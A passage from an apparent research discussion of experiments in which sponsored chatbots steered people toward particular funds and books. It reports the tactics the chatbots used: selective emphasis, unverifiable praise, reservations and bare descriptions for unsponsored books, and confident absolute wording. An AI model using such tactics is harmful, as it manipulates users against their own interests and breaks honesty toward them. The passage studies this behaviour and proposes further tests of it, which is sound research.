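The fund experiment provides almost no evidence of persuasion by selection, because the investors could see every fee. One fund took a commission of 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value. The other took 6 units from each payment and 3 percent of the final value. Someone investing 100 units per period would keep 98 × 0.91, or about 89.2 percent, of the value of a fee-free investment with the first fund, and 94 × 0.97, or about 91.2 percent, with the second. A chatbot promoting the first fund could selectively emphasize the true fact that its commission on each payment was only a third as large, but investors could still calculate from the visible fees that the second fund would leave them with more.

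GPT-5 mini could do the multiplication, and in a separate test it identified the better fund 99 percent of the time when asked neutrally. Many investors evidently relied on its recommendation instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. That may have been a reasonable way to save effort for anyone who thought the chatbot was impartial, since only about 2 percent of the fund's value was at stake. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot and the human advisers sent similar numbers of messages, and that differences in the types of argument they used did not explain the chatbot's advantage.

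Confident language seems to have helped persuaders in the quiz. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and more often used absolute words such as "completely". Persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. This is only a correlation, and DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded people less.

The book experiments offer better evidence of selection. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 27 percent of participants chose a sponsored one, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The order of presentation alone accounts for those 7 points, and what the chatbot said accounts for the other 34 points that bring the share to 61 percent.

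The chatbot rarely lied outright. Demonstrably false praise was only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of unsponsored ones. Plausible claims that nobody could verify from the catalog were much more common, and the difference between sponsored and unsponsored books was 43 points. The chatbot wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. It was 55 points more likely to attach warnings or reservations to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, minimal description.

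The chatbot's treatment of the unsponsored books predicted its success better than how much it praised the sponsored ones. Other things being equal, participants were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot expressed reservations about all of the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones. They were 19 points more likely if it described the unsponsored books only minimally, and 12 points more likely if it linked sponsored books to their tastes. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so some of the association may reflect which participants were easier to persuade.

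A minimal description is close to selective disclosure, since the chatbot has favorable facts about a book and leaves them out. A reservation may be a true fact, a matter of taste or an invention. An experiment could isolate selective disclosure by letting the chatbot choose which catalog sentences to show for each book but not add any words of its own. If people still chose sponsored books far more than 27 percent of the time, selection would explain the difference. Researchers could tell another group how many favorable sentences the chatbot had left out, to test whether people can correct for selection when they know its extent.
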